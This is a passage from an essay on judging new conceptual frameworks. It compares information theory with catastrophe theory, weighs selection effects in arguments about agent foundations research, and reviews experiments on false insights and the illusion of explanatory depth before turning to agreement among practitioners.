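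The tests that favoured Turing's definition of computability don't settle which definition of randomness is right. Martin-Löf's definition is equivalent to one based on compression: a sequence is random in his sense exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, any program in a suitable format that produces the first n digits is at least n − c digits long. This equivalence persuaded some people that his definition was the right one. But in 2004 Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths found that Schnorr's definition is also equivalent to one based on compression, if the programs are restricted in a way that matches his restriction on tests. Nor has anyone found an exact definition that plainly admits only random sequences and another that plainly admits all of them, and shown that the two are equivalent.

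Christopher Porter concluded in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) that we should reject every proposed thesis of this kind, and that we should not judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures the intuitive conception. He had already distinguished two uses for such a definition in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012). One is to help solve problems within a particular theory of probability, as von Mises wanted. The other is to pick out sequences that exemplify certain properties, so that people have something definite to study.

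Carnap would have liked this, because it puts fruitfulness before similarity. Results from ordinary calculus show how several definitions of randomness can each be fruitful. Take a computable function on the numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases. It has a definite slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that the points at which every such function has a slope are exactly those whose binary digits form a computably random sequence. If we also allow computable functions that go down as well as up, provided their total movement is finite, the points are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones, so neither definition can replace the other. Osvald Demuth had discovered essentially this second result in 1975.

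Ending up with several definitions can be progress. Von Mises's critics had an argument that seemed to show that no sequence is random. We now know that it fails at the step that uses a rule to pick out the heads, because that rule need not be computable. Each of the later definitions blocks that step. People also learned that "random" had covered several ideas, as "fewer" had covered two in Galileo's paradox, and they know which of these ideas imply which others. They still have to say which definition they mean when they speak of the random sequences.

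There are three definitions of randomness because a different theorem depends on each. Having several definitions would be less impressive if nobody could relate them to one another or name a theorem that depends on a particular one. Some disagreements over the definition of chaos come close to this, because people choose different properties as the essential one and do not always say what they want the definition for.

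## See what the new concept makes possible: information theory and catastrophe theory

Claude Shannon (1948) defined a measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* so that engineers could work out how fast a telegraph or telephone line can carry messages. In the 1970s, the mathematicians René Thom and Christopher Zeeman promoted catastrophe theory, which deals with systems that jump suddenly when conditions change gradually. Enthusiasts expected each theory to bring order to biology, psychology and the social sciences, and for some years an outsider could easily have thought that the two had similar prospects. Engineers still design equipment around the limits Shannon found, but most catastrophe models of human behaviour failed.

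### Measuring information

John Pierce, a former colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, writes in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that communication engineers before Shannon had a problem none of them had managed to formulate. In 1928 Ralph Hartley had proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. By this measure, two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible patterns is squared. But it doesn't account for some messages being much more likely than others.

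Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages with known probabilities, and ignored what the messages mean. He wanted a measure H of how uncertain the selection is, and required three properties. H should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all the outcomes are equally likely, H should be larger the more of them there are. Finally, splitting a choice into two stages should not change the total. For example, one can choose among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 by tossing a coin and then, half of the time, making a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. So

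H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

Shannon proved that only one formula has all three properties:

H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an H of one bit. Shannon called H "entropy" because physicists already used a formula of this form under that name.

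This derivation resembles the arguments for Turing's definition, since anyone who accepts the three properties has to accept the formula. But Shannon said that his theory did not need the theorem, and that the "real justification" of his definitions would "reside in their implications". In Carnap's terms, he was asking readers to judge the definition by its fruitfulness.

One of his examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the letters before it. Its entropy is

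½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Shannon encoded the letters in binary as 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The receiver needs no gaps between letters, because a string such as 0100110 can only mean ABAC. Half of the letters in a message take one digit, a quarter take two and a quarter take three, so the average is 1.75 digits per letter, compared with 2 if every letter had a two-digit code. This average equals the entropy, and Shannon proved that no code can use fewer digits on average.

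This follows mostly from counting the likely messages. A long message of N letters almost always contains about N/2 As, N/4 Bs, N/8 Cs and N/8 Ds. Each such message has a probability of about 2 to the power −1.75N, so there are about 2 to the power 1.75N of them. We can number them with about 1.75N binary digits, but not with many fewer. All the other messages together are so improbable that giving them long codes barely increases the average length. When the probabilities are less convenient than in this example, engineers can bring the average code length per letter as close to the entropy as they like by encoding long blocks of letters together.

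### Sending messages through noise

Shannon next considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits per second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits per second to find out. Shannon also explained why it is a mistake to subtract only the ten wrong digits and get 990. By that method, a line so noisy that half of the digits are wrong would transmit 500 bits per second, although the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. This is a good example of clearing up a confusion, because Shannon showed which step fails in a tempting argument.

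If noise flips each digit independently with probability p, and the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, the same reasoning gives

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits for each transmitted digit. Shannon called C the capacity of the channel. When noise flips 11 per cent of the digits, C is almost exactly one half.

Repeating each digit makes such a line more reliable but slower. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote reduces errors from 11 to 3.4 per cent, but cuts the speed to a third. Sending it five times reduces them to 1.1 per cent at a fifth of the speed. Eliminating errors almost entirely in this way would slow the line almost to a stop. Shannon proved that there are much better methods. For any speed below one half, there is a code that makes errors as rare as we like, but no code can do this above one half. A long message can therefore be sent reliably using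 only a little more than twice as many digits as it contains.

The proof also relies on counting. In a long block of n digits, the noise flips about 0.11n of them. This can happen in about 2 to the power 0.5n ways, so each block sent can arrive in about that many forms. There are 2ⁿ possible blocks, which leaves room for about 2 to the power 0.5n messages whose possible forms hardly overlap. Shannon imagined choosing the blocks at random and showed that, with slightly fewer messages than this limit, the average error rate over all the random choices is tiny. At least one choice must be as good as the average, so a good set of blocks exists, although Shannon did not construct one.

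A randomly chosen code is useless in practice, because with blocks of a thousand digits the receiver might have to compare each block with around 2^500 possibilities. Shannon acknowledged that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had described codes that came close to the ideal. He included a code by Richard Hamming that adds three check digits to every four message digits and corrects any single error among the seven. But Pierce points out that errors in relay computers, not information theory, had led Hamming to such codes.

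Engineers took more than four decades to get close to Shannon's limit. Around 1960 Robert Gallager devised codes in which each digit belongs to a few small groups, and each group must contain an even number of 1s. The receiver estimates how likely each digit is to be wrong, then repeatedly checks the groups to improve its estimates. This required too much computing at the time, and most engineers forgot about it. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes, in which the receiver also refines its estimates repeatedly. These codes needed less than 20% more signal power than Shannon's minimum.

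Other researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes. A simple version that sends messages at half speed copes with noise that flips up to about 8.4 per cent of the digits. Shannon's limit at that speed is 11 per cent, and more elaborate versions come closer to it. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published the first explicit codes that provably reach capacity on channels of this kind and have a practical decoding method. 5G mobile networks use both Gallager's type of code and Arıkan's.

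### A doubtful review and a bandwagon

*Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, says that in 1948 only a small group of communication engineers could see how important his theory was. The probability theorist Joseph Doob carefully summarised Shannon's paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, then remarked that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The American Mathematical Society reprints the review in *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016).

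Doob had some grounds for complaint, since Shannon openly took liberties with limits in the part about continuous signals. Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin published more careful treatments of the main theorems in 1953. Pierce thought Doob had missed both the engineering importance of Shannon's work and the new field of mathematics it opened.

Doob (1959) still had doubts a decade later. In *Editorial*, he told readers of an information theory journal that an outsider was struck by how few theoretical results there were. He found it even stranger that foundational work seemed to have no effect on applications. He asked whether the mathematics was irrelevant, and whether people needed only to agree on an intuitive use of the word "information".

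Some of the early applications deserved this. In a popular article, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols from the problems of conveying meaning and influencing conduct. He argued that Shannon's work bore on all three, although Shannon had called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. Others estimated how much information the eye and ear take in per second, and Pierce thought their figures unreasonably high. He also thought that most of the papers published on information theory up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work.

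Shannon himself warned in *The Bandwagon* (1956) that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He thought many of its concepts would prove useful in other fields, but said that researchers would have to propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, rather than just "translating words to a new domain". For example, no theorem can establish that people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, because that is a fact about people.

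Even in 1973, Pierce thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare cases, such as receiving signals from the Mariner spacecraft. He had hoped for practical instructions but felt that engineers had gained something more like wisdom, because they now knew roughly what was possible. Inventors had stopped proposing coding schemes as impossible as perpetual motion machines. This benefit of clearer thinking came decades before engineers had codes close to the theoretical limit.

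### Seven kinds of jump

Thom set out catastrophe theory in a 1972 book. The theory deals with systems that settle where some quantity is at a minimum, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. If we slowly reshape the landscape by turning one or more controls, the ball usually moves gradually along with the valley floor. But if the valley gets shallower until it disappears, the ball rolls into another valley, which may be far away. Thom showed that with up to four controls, minima typically appear, merge or vanish in only seven basic ways, however many variables are needed to describe the system. This count excludes arrangements that an arbitrarily small change in the landscape would destroy.

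The most widely used of the seven is the cusp, which has two controls, a and b. The system settles at a value of x that minimises x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx. The slope of this curve is zero at its minima and maxima, so they satisfy

x³ + ax + b = 0.

Suppose a = −3. When b = −3, the only solution is x ≈ 2.1, so the system rests there. As we raise b, x falls smoothly until it reaches 1 at b = 2. The minimum then disappears and x jumps to −2. If we now lower b, the system stays on the lower branch past b = 2 until b = −2, where x has risen to −1, and then x jumps up to 2. When b is between −2 and 2, there are therefore two stable states with an unstable one between them, and the system's history determines which stable state it is in. When a is positive, there is only one solution for every b, so the system never jumps.

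In Scientific American (1976), Zeeman applied the cusp to aggression in animals. He took rage and fear as the controls and the animal's behaviour, from submission to attack, as x. When rage or fear clearly dominates, only one behaviour is likely. When both are strong and roughly equal, the animal may either attack or submit, and neutral behaviour is the least likely. In the equation, b is the difference between fear and rage, and a becomes more negative as both increase. The model implies that an attacking dog will keep attacking for a while as it grows more afraid, then suddenly back down. Zeeman and his collaborators proposed similar models of stock market crashes, prison riots, anorexia and, with Carlos Isnard, a nation's decision to go to war.

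### The case against the models

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) used Isnard and Zeeman's war model as its main example. They argued that such models were merely restatements of the fact that sudden changes occur. They also argued that the models used no deep mathematics and relied on ambiguous or far-fetched assumptions, and that simpler tools could do everything the models did better. They called Thom's theorem "inherently uninformative for applications".

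The theorem's guarantee helps explain this last charge. Near a suitable point, a system that meets Thom's conditions looks like x³ + ax + b = 0 once we replace the original variables with new ones. The new variables may be almost any smooth functions of the old ones, and the theorem does not specify which. We therefore cannot work out how much fear will make a dog stop attacking, or learn anything about dogs from the values −2 and 2. Feigenbaum's ratio of 4.669, by contrast, stays the same when we change variables smoothly, so physicists could look for it in liquid helium. Thom's theorem also assumes that something is at a minimum, and Zeeman had no independent evidence that a dog's behaviour minimises anything.

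The delay before the dog backs down is still a testable prediction, but it does not depend on the theorem, because anyone can draw a curve that folds back on itself. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that magnets respond to a changing field with a similar delay.

Catastrophe theory went out of fashion quickly. *Science* ran a sceptical article in 1977 titled *Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes*, and Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, describes a brief and brilliant rise to fame followed by disappointment. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory, and finds that following it shows how limited the theory's relevance is.

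Others thought the reaction had gone too far. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blamed much of the hostility on overly simple applications that were never meant for statistical testing. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, asked whether economists had discarded the theory's useful parts along with its flawed ones, and defended using it where its assumptions hold. Rosser was partly answering the science writer John Horgan, who had ridiculed cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory together as fads.

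Rosser's position has some support. In 2009 Jozef Baruník and Miloslav Vošvrda fitted a cusp model to data from American stock markets. It explained the crash of October 1987 better than the alternative models they tried, but the alternatives better explained the drop after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baruník and Vošvrda took this as a sign that forces inside the market caused the first crash and an outside event caused the second. Two crashes are not much evidence, but they did test the cusp model, which could have done worse than the alternatives on both.

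The theory did best in optics. Light follows paths whose travel time is a minimum or at least does not change for small deviations, so physicists already had the kind of quantity that Thom's theorem requires. The bright curve that sunlight makes at the bottom of a cup has a sharp point, which is one of Thom's cusps. From the late 1970s Michael Berry and others used Thom's classification to identify the stable patterns that focused light can form. They also calculated that, compared with its surroundings, the point should get about 1.41 times brighter when the wavelength is halved, and the smooth edge about 1.26 times brighter. These ratios do not depend on the details of the cup, so here experimenters can test the theory's numerical predictions.

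### What people could have known at the time

Rigour would have been a poor guide for comparing the two theories. Thom's classification was a deep theorem, and leading mathematicians had helped complete its proof, while others spent years tidying up Shannon's proofs. Both theories became fashionable, so popularity would not have helped either. Their supporters' modesty would not have distinguished them, because Weaver's hopes for information theory were as broad as Zeeman's for the cusp.

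A more revealing test is to take the theorem away from an application and see what remains. An engineer whose line flips 11 per cent of digits knows from Shannon's theorem that a reliable code is possible at two fifths of full speed but not at three fifths. Without the theorem, the engineer would not know whether a code at either speed was worth looking for. Taking Thom's theorem away from the model of the dog changes hardly anything. Zahler and Sussmann applied essentially this test only about a year after Zeeman's article appeared, when they objected that the models used no deep mathematics.

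Readers could also have asked what would count against each theory. Anyone who found a code averaging 1.7 digits per letter for the source with four letters would have proved Shannon wrong, and telephone companies had financial reasons to want one. Nobody had to observe nature to check this, so a mathematical theory can be open to refutation without making predictions in the usual sense. Zeeman's models were harder to refute. If an animal backed down earlier than expected, he could redraw the surface. If people settled on a compromise instead of one of two extremes, he could switch to the butterfly, a more complicated catastrophe with four controls and room for a third stable state.

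Information theory also cleared up a confusion among engineers, but it is less clear whose confusion catastrophe theory cleared up. Engineers had argued about how much a noisy line could carry, and Shannon corrected a mistake that a competent engineer might make. Catastrophe theorists could say they explained how gradual causes produce sudden effects, but this did not puzzle engineers who had watched a loaded column buckle. It is also hard to name a dispute about dogs or wars that psychologists or historians could not settle until they had the cusp.

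Nobody in 1948 could have known that practical codes would come so close to Shannon's limit. His proof gave no method for finding them, and computers that made Gallager's decoding method practical were decades away. A critic who required working codes within ten years would have judged the theory a failure. Similarly, someone reading Zahler and Sussmann in 1977 could see what was wrong with the model of war, but not whether later statisticians would find better ways to fit a cusp to data. A sensible judge would therefore have asked early what a theory ruled out and how its theorem was used, and allowed much more time for the inventions that might follow.

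### Counting the failures

People who defend work like agent foundations often mention Turing and Shannon, as Altair did in his dialogue with Van Nostrand. The anonymous critic who commented on Altair's *Agent foundations* calls this a selection effect that makes the approach look better than it is: "You only ever hear about the cool math stuff that becomes useful later on". Most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and for every elegant set of rules that describes the world there are infinitely many that do not. Elegance is therefore weak evidence that a theory will apply to anything. For example, Thom's classification of seven catastrophes is beautiful but helps very little in explaining prison riots.

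Even successful concepts can seem less disputed in hindsight than they were. In *The Historiographic Conception of Information*, Geoghegan (2008) studied how people wrote about Shannon after his death in 2001, and found that they turned disputed histories of computing and information theory into a single authoritative story. That story leaves out that Doob still doubted the usefulness of the mathematics in 1959.

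A commenter called aysja replied to the critic with a list of ideas that came from thinking about first principles, including formal logic, information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. Aysja accepted that there is a selection effect, but pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experimental science is hopeless. An approach with a low success rate can also be worth pursuing, because a few successes may outweigh all the failures.

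The critic answered that experimenters discard ideas because observations contradict them, so the discarded ideas show that the system works. But a mathematician can go on proving correct theorems about a framework that fits nothing. This difference is real, but it does not answer the point about value. If one framework in a hundred succeeds, the approach is worthwhile as long as that success justifies the effort of a hundred attempts. Failed frameworks take more effort if nobody discards them, because people keep working on them. The critic's point therefore increases the effort that a success must justify, but it does not settle whether the approach is worthwhile.

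Aysja's argument has a different weakness because it bases its estimate of a success's value on the most famous cases. It may also give Turing and Shannon too much credit. Church and Post reached equivalents of Turing's definition at about the same time, and according to Pierce, Norbert Wiener independently derived Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with a certain kind of noise. If Turing and Shannon had done something else, other people would probably have found part of the same results, though perhaps much later. The value of supporting such work lies in getting the results sooner or in a better form, which is worth less than all modern computing and communication.

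Neither side counted successes and failures. A fair count would require choosing frameworks without knowing how they turned out, for instance by searching old conference programmes and grant records for every theory that people then expected to unify or clarify a subject. A list made from memory would not be enough. Aysja chose examples that succeeded, while Horgan chose ones he considered fads. Even old records would miss some failures, since Altair says in the same discussion that more work is thrown away before it produces any theorem than afterwards.

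The count would also need a definition of success and a fixed age at which to judge each framework. Information theory would score much lower after eleven years, when Doob wrote his editorial, than after fifty. Catastrophe theory would count as a success in optics and a failure in the study of war, so scoring each application separately might be better. To answer aysja's point about forgotten experiments, somebody would have to count experimental research programmes in the same way and compare their costs with those of the frameworks.

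It would also help to record whether each framework began with a problem that others had already stated, as Turing's and Shannon's did. If most of the successful ones did, even an accurate success rate for all frameworks would be too high an estimate for agent foundations, which may lack such a problem.

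## Find out whether the feeling of clarity can be trusted

A researcher working on a new framework often has little to judge it by except a feeling of clarity. Altair conceded that people can have this feeling when their beliefs make no sense, but he did not say how often that happens. Psychologists have studied the reliability of two related feelings, the sudden "aha" when an answer comes to mind and the settled sense of knowing how something works.

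### Insight as a sign of being right

*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with word puzzles and visual puzzles. In one type, people saw the words "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and looked for one word that forms a compound with each ("apple"). They had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, and after answering they reported whether the answer came by sudden insight or deliberate analysis. According to Otto, in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, 94 per cent of insight answers to the word puzzles were correct, compared with 78 per cent of analytic ones. For the visual puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent.

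Salvi and her colleagues think insights are more often correct because they arrive complete or not at all, whereas people working step by step can guess when time runs short. In the visual puzzles, 72 per cent of the answers given in the last five seconds were wrong. If this explanation is right, part of insight's advantage comes from a deadline that researchers do not face. The instructions may account for another part. *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) quotes a typical version, which tells participants that an insight comes with some confidence that the answer is correct. People who follow it will not report insights for answers they doubt, and doubted answers are probably wrong more often anyway.

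Answers reached by insight can also be right more often than answers reached by analysis and still usually be wrong. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* compared the two in more than 400 people, using three types of word puzzle. Insight answers were correct more often on all three, but on the hardest type only 38 per cent of them were correct, compared with 19 per cent of analytic answers.

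Danek and Wiley showed 70 students videos of 37 magic tricks and asked how the magician had done them. The students sometimes had aha experiences when their explanations were wrong. These "false insights" were on average less pleasant, less sudden and less certain than true ones, although nobody had told the students which of their answers were wrong.

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. In their first experiment, 150 students studied lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved anagrams. Some anagrams were misleading, such as one that looked like a scrambled "gardener" but whose solution was "endanger". Students reported an aha moment for a wrong answer on 37 per cent of the misleading anagrams, compared with 7 to 9 per cent of the others. On average, they rated the intensity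 of false insights at 5.8 out of 10 and correct ones at 6.1. This difference is much too small to use for judging whether a particular insight is false. Years of reading the same literature may also prime a researcher more thoroughly than a list of ten words.

### Insights that spill over

*The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an aha moment can make an unrelated claim seem true. In the study, 300 people read statements with a scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (example from Indiana Public Media, 2023). They tried to unscramble the word and then rated how true the statement was. Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence about the weights of metals, but people rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was stronger when they reported an aha moment.

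Another possible explanation is that people who already know that lithium is the lightest metal find the anagram easier. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, reduced this problem by using claims that nobody can show to be true or false, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" (illusion). They recruited 1,500 people, then another 1,500 to check the result. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), people in the first sample rated claims 7.2 on average when they had an aha moment and 6.4 when they did not. In the second sample, the averages were 7.3 and 6.5. Existing beliefs could still explain some of this difference, since someone who doubts free will may think of "illusion" sooner.

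A further experiment with 1,564 people, of whom 676 remained in the analysis, deals with this objection better because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. One group solved each anagram as part of the unfinished claim and rated the claim immediately, giving an average of 6.9. Another solved the anagram, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim, which they rated at 6.0 on average, the same as people who rated each claim before solving an anagram. Laukkonen and his colleagues conclude that the feeling has to coincide with the claim to affect belief. But the group that waited had also solved the anagrams without seeing the unfinished claims, so perhaps people believe a sentence more when they have completed it themselves. If so, someone who has just completed a definition would still have reason to distrust their confidence in it.

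### From puzzles to research

Research insights are harder to study because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Grimmer and colleagues mention the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who said of the idea behind his work on prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work". He was right, but he needed months to prove it. Stories like his are a poor guide to how reliable insights are, because people seldom talk about insights that failed. Salvi ran her experiments partly for this reason.

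The tasks also differ from research. *It's a kind of magic*, an earlier study of the tricks, argues that people naturally want to know how a trick works, which makes the task less artificial than those in most puzzle research. But a student spends about a minute on a trick, and the magician knows the answer. The type of problem matters too. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, the correlation between being right and feeling an aha was 0.40 for puzzles designed to require insight, but only 0.24 for other problems. Much of research is like the other problems, because it consists of long chains of ordinary steps.

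The most important difference may be how many ideas are right to begin with. In an early study that Danek and Wiley describe, Janet Metcalfe asked people to keep rating how close they felt to a solution. The ratings jumped suddenly before 76 per cent of the correct solutions, but also before 52 per cent of the incorrect ones. Suppose the same percentages held for a field in which one idea in twenty is right. Of 1,000 ideas, 50 would be right, and 38 of those would follow a jump, but so would 494 of the 950 wrong ones. An idea that followed a jump would therefore have only a 7 per cent chance of being right. If half of all ideas were right, the chance would be 59 per cent. Nobody knows the true percentages for research, but the calculation shows why a feeling that works well for easy puzzles can mislead people in a field where most ideas are wrong.

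### Knowing how a zip works

Most claims of deconfusion rest more on a lasting sense of understanding than on a sudden insight. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this sense in 2002, beginning with sixteen graduate students at Yale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zip and a can opener. For each of four items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how it works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

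Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, and called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once when they have forgotten a capital, but they can use a zip every day without ever having to say how the teeth lock. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied the same illusion in 48 children from each of three school years.

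A later study, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suggests that people partly confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. A theorist may similarly know how to use a term in a proof without knowing what it explains. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also makes people less confident that they understand unrelated ones. A fall in confidence therefore does not show where the gap is, and the theorist has to look for the missing step in the explanation itself.

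It is less clear how far the illusion affects scientists working on their own subjects. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take the possibility seriously. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, saying that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Their evidence is mostly historical examples and statistical puzzles, so it shows that experts make such mistakes but not how often. The illusion does little harm in everyday life, because someone who cannot explain a zip can ask an engineer, but people trying to produce the first good definition of something have no expert to ask.

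### A feeling or a skill

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists should largely ignore the sense of understanding. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, summarises his two reasons: biases easily distort the feeling, and scientists can better recognise a good explanation by checking whether the model makes good predictions. The experiments on insight and explanation mostly support the first reason, but the second is little help to a field that makes few predictions.

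Henk de Regt replied in 2004 that Trout had attacked only the feeling of understanding. Scientists also need to understand a theory well enough to use it, because it does not come with instructions for applying it to each new situation. They have to decide what to leave out and which approximations to make. De Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if its qualities suit their skills for doing this. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks proposed testing intelligibility by whether a scientist can see the typical consequences of a theory without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

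Trout could accept this test, since other people can observe whether someone passes it. But someone can be skilled at using a theory that is false. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and that air could absorb only so much of it. They could explain without calculation why a candle goes out in a sealed jar, but phlogiston does not exist. Successful prediction is not a complete safeguard either. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that people who build a model that predicts well may still misunderstand why it works.

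Nguyen suggests that, because we cannot investigate everything thoroughly, we use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal to stop. If a system of thought seems clear enough, people can therefore stop before they find its mistakes. Such a system makes scattered facts seem to fit together, and its users can then classify and explain new events with little effort. Real understanding has the same effects, but a system that does not have to be accurate can produce more of them. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which can attribute every disagreement to a hidden enemy, and official scores that reduce something complicated, such as quality of life, to one number.

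A false feeling of clarity can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Nguyen notes that bureaucracies often adopt scores for good reasons, and a theorist may likewise prefer a tidy framework because it is easier to work with. He also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of thinking is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. A young field with many failed proposals may not meet that condition. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence, but it fits the experiments well. It implies that a good time to start testing a framework is when it begins to feel clear.

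### Four checks on a claimed clarification

A researcher can try the idea on a case it was not built for. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton gave the right answer to a problem about dice and a wrong explanation of it. In 1693 Samuel Pepys asked him whether a player is most likely to throw at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton calculated that the first is most likely, at 66.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 and 59.7 for the others. He explained, roughly, that a player with six dice wins with any six, while a player with twelve can throw a six and still lose.

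If we count fives as well as sixes, this explanation still implies that six dice are better. But the chance of at least one success with six dice is 91.2 per cent, and the chance of at least two with twelve is 94.6 per cent. If Newton had spent a few minutes on this variant, he would have seen that he had not found the reason. Ideally someone else chooses the new case, and the researcher writes down an answer before working it out in full.

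The other checks are to find the mistake in an old puzzle, to name something the idea rules out, and to see whether an outsider can apply the idea without help. Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole, is a good example of an idea that passes them. Shiffrin and colleagues give these figures from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz for the average number of children in Canadian families between 1971 and 1976:

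| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both inside and outside Quebec, but fewer in Canada as a whole. It is tempting to argue that a group with the higher average in both places must have the higher average overall. The mistake is to assume that both overall averages give the two places the same weight. Families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3 per cent of the French-speaking families lived but only 6.1 per cent of the English-speaking ones. The overall averages are therefore

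French: 0.853 × 1.80 + 0.147 × 2.14 = 1.85

English: 0.061 × 1.64 + 0.939 × 1.97 = 1.95.

Someone who understands this can also say when a reversal is impossible. If the same share of both groups had lived in Quebec, the French-speaking average would have been higher by 0.16 or 0.17, whatever that share was, so anyone who reported a reversal would have made an arithmetical error. The reversal also requires the ranges of possible averages for the two groups to overlap. If French-speaking families in Quebec had averaged 2.00 children, the French-speaking average could not have fallen below 2.00 and the English-speaking average could not have risen above 1.97, so there could have been no reversal however the families were distributed.

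The same idea applies to university admissions. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted a larger share of male graduate applicants than female ones, although most departments did not favour men. Someone who understands the Canadian table will suspect that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Peter Bickel and his colleagues confirmed this in 1975.

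The researcher can run the check with an outsider by handing over a written definition and a few cases, then comparing answers only after both have written them down. Agreement shows that the definition is clear, but not that it is the right one. For example, any two careful readers of Devaney's definition of chaos will agree that it excludes the map with the clock hand, but some people want a definition that includes that map.

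Disagreement can reveal a confusion that nobody had noticed. In 1967 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a school that weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year. Individual pupils gain or lose weight, but the boys' average stays the same, and so does the girls' lower average. One statistician concludes that the year affected boys and girls alike. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight, finds that the boys ended up heavier on average, and concludes that boys gained more.

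Lord thought the second conclusion absurd, and Shiffrin and colleagues agree. They point out that running the same method backwards, starting from boys and girls who weigh the same at the end of the year, gives the opposite result. Other respected statisticians have defended the second conclusion, some by arguing that the causal question is ambiguous. Both of Lord's statisticians can do the arithmetic correctly and feel that the matter is clear, but they cannot settle their disagreement until they say which pupils they want to compare and why.

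## Weigh agreement among practitioners

By one common standard, a conceptual problem is solved when the people who work on it agree that it is. Lord's puzzle is still unsolved by this standard, because statisticians have disagreed about it for more than half a century. Altair used the standard when he told Van Nostrand that people in fields like his generally agree on whether someone has resolved their confusion. An outsider can apply it easily by asking practitioners. But practitioners may also agree because they had the same teachers, or because everyone who disagreed has left. Philosophers have examined the standard closely because they often disagree about whether problems in their own subject are solved.

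### Measuring convergence

David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), measures progress by "large collective convergence to the truth" on a field's big questions. Collective convergence is an increase in agreement on an answer over a period. The big questions are those the field considered big at the start of the period. Even a successful field would score badly on today's big questions, because disagreement among experts is part of what makes a question big. Convergence is large if it matches that of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. It must also be toward the truth, because a field that comes to agree on a mistake has gone backwards.

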